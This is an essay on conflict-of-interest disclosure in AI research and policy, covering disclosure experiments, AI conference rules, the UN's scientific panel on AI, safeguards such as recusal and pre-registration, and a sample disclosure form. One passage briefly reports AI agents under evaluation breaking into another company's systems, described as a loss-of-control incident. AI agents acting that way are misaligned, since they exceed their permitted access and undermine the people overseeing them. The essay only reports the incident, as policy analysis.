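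Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so each received advice from another student who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators knew about this incentive.

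| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| High estimate, conflict hidden | $20 | $17 |
| High estimate, conflict disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure raised the advice by about $4. Estimators discounted it by about $6 instead of $3, which was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up further from the truth than people who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned.

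The students were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas a chief executive makes claims year after year in front of rivals and journalists. The effect may therefore be weaker for public claims about AI, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied advisers who recommended the worse of two lotteries because they earned money if the other person chose it. People who learned of the payment trusted the advice less but followed it more often, apparently because refusing would have looked like an accusation or denied the adviser a reward. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A legislator who learns of an expert's shares from a briefing paper should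 therefore feel freer to ignore the advice than one who hears about them from the expert in person.

The most encouraging result is that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it, and then gave better advice (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014, *Nothing to Declare*). An AI evaluator can likewise refuse a consulting fee, but a founder cannot easily avoid owning the company.

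Disclosing conflicts of interest to experts has done little to change their judgments. In a randomised trial published in the *BMJ* in 2019, John, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 838 peer reviewers who assessed 1,480 manuscripts for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Half the reviewers received the authors' full conflict declarations before reading the manuscript. They gave an average quality rating of 2.74 out of 5, against 2.70 in the other group, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.14. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declarations gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings than those who did not, at 2.96 against 2.85.

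That result doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong, because a reviewer who judges the methods carefully may have no reason to mark a sound paper down. But reviewers usually cannot see unpublished trials or abandoned analyses, where medical researchers found much of the bias.

### What Open Payments changed

The United States has tried making companies, instead of authors, report payments. Since 2014 anyone has been able to search Open Payments, a government database in which drug and device companies list what they pay doctors. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) estimated that disclosure cut average monthly payments by only about 2 per cent, and by less for the doctors who had received the most. Few patients used the database at first. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) surveyed American adults around the time of its launch and found that 65 per cent had recently seen a doctor who took industry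 money, but only 5 per cent knew whether their own doctor did.

Researchers gained more from the database than patients did, because they could compare authors' declarations with the companies' records. In one comparison, only 15 per cent of doctors who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices consistently named the company in their papers. A similar database for AI would list grants, fees, computing credits and shares, so researchers could skip most of the searching through CVs and acknowledgements.

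*Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on conflict-of-interest policies in drug and device research. It concludes that disclosure does little to reduce the risk of bias and should not be the main policy priority. In typical surveys, most journals had rules for authors, but only about a third had them for editors or for reviewers. Enforcement was weak. American rules, for example, restrict people with conflicts from sitting on the boards that approve research on human subjects, but do not require them to tell the board's chair about the conflict.

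Universities can also undermine their own rules. Graham and colleagues describe research in Denmark where policies to commercialise science pushed doctors towards the industry ties that conflict-of-interest policies were supposed to control. AI departments that encourage professors to found companies have the same problem.

The review is much less useful for choosing an alternative. Almost all the studies in it examined disclosure, and Graham and colleagues found little or no research on other policies. Disclosure has a poor record partly because researchers have studied it far more than the alternatives.

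### What AI authors have to declare

NeurIPS requires authors to declare funding for the work and related financial interests outside it. The declaration goes in the acknowledgements, which authors leave out of the anonymous version that reviewers read, so it can inform readers of the published paper but cannot affect whether the paper is accepted. The Association for Computational Linguistics had no such requirement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked. Its checklist for responsible research covers matters such as computing budgets and annotators' pay, but not authors' investments. Conferences do ask about other conflicts, such as shared employers and recent co-authors, to stop people from reviewing their friends' papers.

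Leading journals go further. *Nature* requires authors to declare employment, consulting fees, patents, and shares in companies that could gain or lose from the paper. The standard disclosure form in medical publishing covers the previous 36 months and includes stock options and gifts of equipment. However, much AI research is never published in a journal, and these rules don't cover a company's launch page or system card.

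A broader standard, the 14-item GUIDE-LLM checklist, appeared in June 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). Feuerriegel and colleagues asked 68 experts to rate draft items, revised them, and then had 80 experts vote on each one, keeping items that won more than two thirds of the votes. They included competing interests because many researchers who use language models have ties to large technology companies or have received computing resources from them. They acknowledge that some of the experts were also checklist authors.

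*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reproduces the item's full instructions. Authors should declare research money, free computing or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. These companies include AI investors as well as developers. The instructions apply "regardless of whether or not you believe they impacted the research", which addresses the common excuse that a tie seemed irrelevant.

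Disclosure forms should have a separate question for each kind of interest, because the completed forms leave readers unsure what an omission means. Marks and Vollberg disclosed that Marks works for a bank and that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models, and stated that no support came from AI companies. The whole answer in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) is "No funding or collaboration with LLM developers." Neither answer mentions shares or relatives. The authors may have had none to declare, or they may have skipped part of a long question, and a reader can't tell which.

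### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a harder test because governments are supposed to rely on its judgement. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. It publishes an annual report and can issue short briefs between reports.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, panel members must disclose "all financial, professional, or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest". The UN relies on this rule, and on members serving in a personal capacity, to keep their advice impartial. The UN also says that its secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. It does not explain who reads the disclosures or what happens when a member has a conflict.

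The gap goes back to the panel's founding. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

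The short biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page list current or past roles at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. They also list a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing and the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Anyone can look up these roles, but the biographies don't include members' shares, fees or grants.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published in Tech Policy Press in July. The panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not published the amounts, any conditions, or the members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also disclose that Dignum belonged to the UN body that recommended creating it, and the site's editors add that Tech Policy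 Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The panel needs donors because the resolution directed the UN to support it "within existing resources". When a journalist pointed out at a press conference that there were no such resources, Secretary-General António Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding money for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN transcript.

On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first brief, on an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, reports that the panel found that stopping the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. Four days later Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that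 the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The acknowledgement does not show that the brief would have been different without the ties. It is also unclear which way the ties would have influenced it. A donor who holds Anthropic shares might welcome criticism of OpenAI but dislike a finding that training methods both companies use are unsafe. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the brief treated the break-in as a technical failure of the model and neglected the company's liability, an emphasis that could suit OpenAI. Published declarations would have let critics predict how each tie would influence the panel and then check the brief against those predictions.

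Tucker and colleagues also raise the problem that the panel relied heavily on results from developers and people close to them for the claims about capability in its July report, even though it warned there that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems. Declarations would not have solved this problem, because even forty members with no financial interests would have had to work with the same evidence.

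### How three older bodies do it

Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), all of which collect declarations but treat them very differently.

| Body | Who sees the declarations | What a conflict leads to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone, in a searchable database | Limits on the expert's role; people with current company jobs or shares in the industry generally cannot take part | Fewer experts to choose from |
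| WHO | WHO staff, with relevant interests disclosed at meetings and in reports | Full, partial or no participation | Staff have much discretion |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The committee can require the person to resolve the conflict or give up the role | Outsiders cannot check its decisions |
| UN AI panel | No public declarations by July 2026 | No procedure described in the UN's public account | Outsiders cannot check the declarations or their handling |

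The IPCC's policy also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strongly held view. Under the policy, a scientist who firmly believes something but gains nothing if others accept it has no conflict, though the IPCC still tries to balance its author teams. The distinction would help the AI panel, whose members include well-known advocates of particular views about AI risk.

Tucker and colleagues prefer the EMA's openness for the AI panel, and the case for it is strong. Under the EMA's system, a member's declared interests would have been public without a newspaper investigation. Confidential review can work when people trust the reviewers, but a new panel with an undefined procedure has not yet earned that trust. Some experts, however, will decline to put their household finances online. Reporting those finances in bands of value would reduce that objection but not remove it.

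Other critics want to exclude experts who have conflicts of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Experts on the EU scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act are meant to be independent of AI providers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that officials cannot "actively manage" conflicts in a field where companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. It adds that a company could get the panel's decisions overturned in court by showing that an expert was not impartial.

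Whether a panel should exclude people with financial interests depends largely on what the panel does. If it helps to enforce a law against particular companies, it should exclude their employees, as a court would. A panel that summarises research loses more by excluding company scientists, because they know about unreleased models. It can ask them for evidence without letting them write the conclusions.

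### Safeguards that change incentives

Disclosure leaves the financial interest in place, so the audience has to correct for it. Other safeguards remove the interest or the opportunity to act on it.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A conflicted person's vote or drafting | Lost expertise | Declare a narrow interest; persuade colleagues in private |
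| Pooled funding at arm's length | A donor's power over questions and the next grant | Administration; donors may give less | Make side grants; choose who runs the pool |
| Outside testers with guaranteed access and freedom to publish | Convenient tests and buried results | Security risks, staff time, delay | Supply a weaker version; threaten future access |
| Registration before an evaluation | Reporting the best of several attempts | Paperwork and less flexibility | Run the test privately first |
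| Scored public forecasts | Bold predictions that everyone later forgets | Time to write precise questions | Stay vague, choose distant dates or say nothing |
| Penalties for false capability claims | Statements that outsiders can disprove | Lawsuits, and caution about true claims | Make true but selective statements |

Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied disclosure and recusal on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of all committee members recused themselves. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

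Pham-Kanter (2014) examined almost 1,400 committee members and found that the bias was concentrated among those with a financial tie only to the drug's maker, who were more likely to vote for approval. Those who served on that company's advisory board had about five times the odds of doing so. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that recusal should start with people tied to one side, whether or not they have done anything wrong. For the UN's brief on OpenAI, such a rule would cover the member from Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and those from Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with it.

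Pooling donations weakens each donor's threat to withdraw. An evaluator that gets 60 per cent of its income from one foundation could have to close if it offended that foundation. If ten equal donors supplied the same 60 per cent through a pool, losing one would cost the evaluator 6 per cent of its income. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use pooled or protected money for this reason, so that no government's contribution pays for a particular output.

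Pooled funding helps only if the donors want different things. Rival tobacco companies jointly financed the Center for Indoor Air Research, but they all stood to lose from evidence that secondhand smoke is harmful, so their interests did not balance each other. The Health Effects Institute has a better structure, because both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines pay for it. When industry disputed a study that linked fine particles in the air to deaths, the institute had the data reanalysed and in 2000 broadly confirmed the result. An AI equivalent might combine money from rival laboratories, governments and insurers, and let a board without ties to any of them choose the projects.

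Outside testing blocks more ways of shaping the evidence than any other safeguard in the table, but its value depends on the terms of access. An evaluator that needs the company's goodwill to test the next model has an interest in writing a gentle report, even if the company doesn't pay it. Access should be guaranteed by a law, or by a long contract that the company can't cancel after a bad result. The company may need time to fix a security flaw before publication, but the delay should have a fixed limit, such as 90 days. The evaluator should also state which version it tested and which requests the company refused. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files could show whether the company later released the same version, though it would not reveal differences in the surrounding software.

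The evidence for registration is unusually striking. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit. From 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8 per cent) did. Other things changed at the same time, including the treatments given to comparison groups, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

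Cheating on registration would be much easier in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, but a company can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score, and register the test in the morning. Suppose it privately runs 20 benchmarks, beats its rival on ten, and registers five of those. The registry would show five predictions and five successes. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the questions secret and drawing a fresh set after the company has registered the model, settings and number of attempts. It would also have to publish every registered test that never produced a result.

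Scored forecasts are cheap, but the reward for accuracy is tiny compared with the value of a large shareholding. An employee who thinks an event has a 40 per cent chance but forecasts 70 per cent adds 0.09 to the expected Brier penalty. If the organisers take $1,000 from a prize for each full point, the exaggeration costs the employee $90 on average. Someone with $1 million in shares would gain more than that if the forecast raised the share price by 0.01 per cent. A published record might deter exaggeration better than a prize, provided that investors and journalists consult it. Companies could also agree to answer a fixed set of questions each year, which would stop their leaders from choosing only safe questions.

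A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. If a false claim brings in $50 million and regulators catch one such claim in ten, the fine must be more than $500 million. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the US Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 in penalties for false claims about their use of AI. That may be enough to deter a small firm, but it would be negligible for a large AI company.

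Penalties for false statements also miss most of the documented misleading claims about AI capabilities. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra with its own adapter and the lower score from the standard harness were both accurate, so such penalties would apply to neither. If courts punished honest mistakes, the penalties could also discourage companies from describing their models' abilities or dangers at all. A narrower duty to publish the settings, the number of attempts and the version tested would be easier to enforce, because an investigator could check the disclosures against the company's logs.

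Combining registration with outside testing seems to be the most useful safeguard for capability claims, because it limits the selective choices that did the most visible damage in medicine. Neither helps much with opinions about catastrophic risk, where recusal and varied funding matter more. All of these safeguards still require accurate declarations, because nobody can recuse a person or balance a group without knowing who has which interests.

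### A model disclosure form

The form below is for an author of a paper on AI, though a panel member could use it with small changes. It is filled in for Mara Lind, an invented researcher who has compared four companies' coding agents. The companies and the foundation are also invented.

| Question | Mara Lind's answer |
|---|---|
| Jobs at companies that build, sell or invest in AI, past four years | Engineer at Corvane, March 2023 to June 2025 |
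| Job offers, applications or talks under way | Interview at Tessel in October 2026; no offer yet |
| Shares, options or other holdings, whenever acquired | Corvane shares worth $100,000 to $500,000; no other direct holdings |
| Grants, past four years | $80,000 from the Orrin Foundation, which paid for this study |
| Fees, travel and gifts, past four years | $4,000 from Tessel for a talk in May 2026 |
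| Free computing, early access or private data | $25,000 in computing credits and two weeks' early access from Tessel |
| Interests of partner, parents, siblings and children | Partner sells chips for Dunmarrow and holds $10,000 to $100,000 of its shares |
| Funders' own holdings, as far as known | The Orrin Foundation owns Corvane shares; amount unknown |
| Who could read, delay, change or stop the paper | Tessel could read it for ten days to look for security flaws, but could not change or stop it |
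| Tests run but not reported | One of six; the registry has the data and the reason |
| Which result each interest would favour | Shares and the foundation: Corvane. Fee, credits and interview: Tessel. Partner's job: high scores for all four |
| Steps taken to limit the effect | A colleague without ties scored the answers with company names removed |

Authors would have to write "none" wherever they have nothing to declare, and a blank would make the form incomplete. The four-year limit would not apply to holdings, because authors still profit from old shares when the price rises. Reporting holdings in bands of value would protect some privacy while still distinguishing a trivial stake from one that could pay off a mortgage.

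In a standard declaration, Lind might have written only "previously worked at Corvane". A reader would then have expected a bias towards Corvane and missed Lind's several reasons to please Tessel. Lind's own account of the likely direction of bias could be wrong or self-serving, so researchers should code the direction again without seeing the paper's results. But recording Lind's account before publication gives them a dated prediction to test.

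The journal should publish the answers as searchable data. Relatives' names can stay in a confidential file. Since declarations had little effect on reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, editors should not expect the form alone to correct a paper's conclusions. They could use it to decide which papers need a reviewer from outside the field or an independent rerun of the main test.

### An audit of the form

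A group of conferences could test whether the form works by randomly assigning research groups to either the new form or the usual short statement. The organisers would have to tell each group its assignment at least a year before submission. If authors saw the form only after finishing the paper, it could not discourage them from taking a fee or change what they wrote.

The audit should start with honesty. Investigators who don't know which form an author completed would search CVs, company lists, grant databases and securities filings, then calculate what share of the ties they find the author had declared. Suppose the usual statement captures every known tie in 50 per cent of papers that have any, and the organisers hope for 65 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement requires

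(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167 papers with ties in each group

If half of all papers have ties, the investigators would have to search the histories of authors on about 334 papers per group. These searches would miss private holdings, so the organisers could also ask a random sample of authors for confidential proof, such as a brokerage statement, and pay them for providing it.

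Declarations could improve without the claims becoming less biased, so coders would also judge, with names removed, whether each paper's conclusions favour the companies its authors have ties to. The comparison should include everyone who had a tie before the trial began, even those who have since dropped it. Otherwise, if the form led the more scrupulous authors to drop their ties, only the others would remain in the tied group, and the form could appear to have made bias worse.

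If 60 per cent of these papers favour the companies under the usual statement, detecting a fall to 50 per cent requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 384 papers in each group

The organisers would need more papers because those from the same research group resemble each other. With ten papers per group and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the organisers would need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 730 on each side. Several large AI conferences together could supply that many.

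The organisers should decide how they will respond to each possible result before they start. If authors declare more ties but their conclusions stay the same, the conferences should keep the form as a record for editors and researchers, and use registration or independent reruns to reduce bias. If conclusions become more favourable to the companies under the new form, as the advice did in the coin experiment, the conferences should stop using the form on its own.
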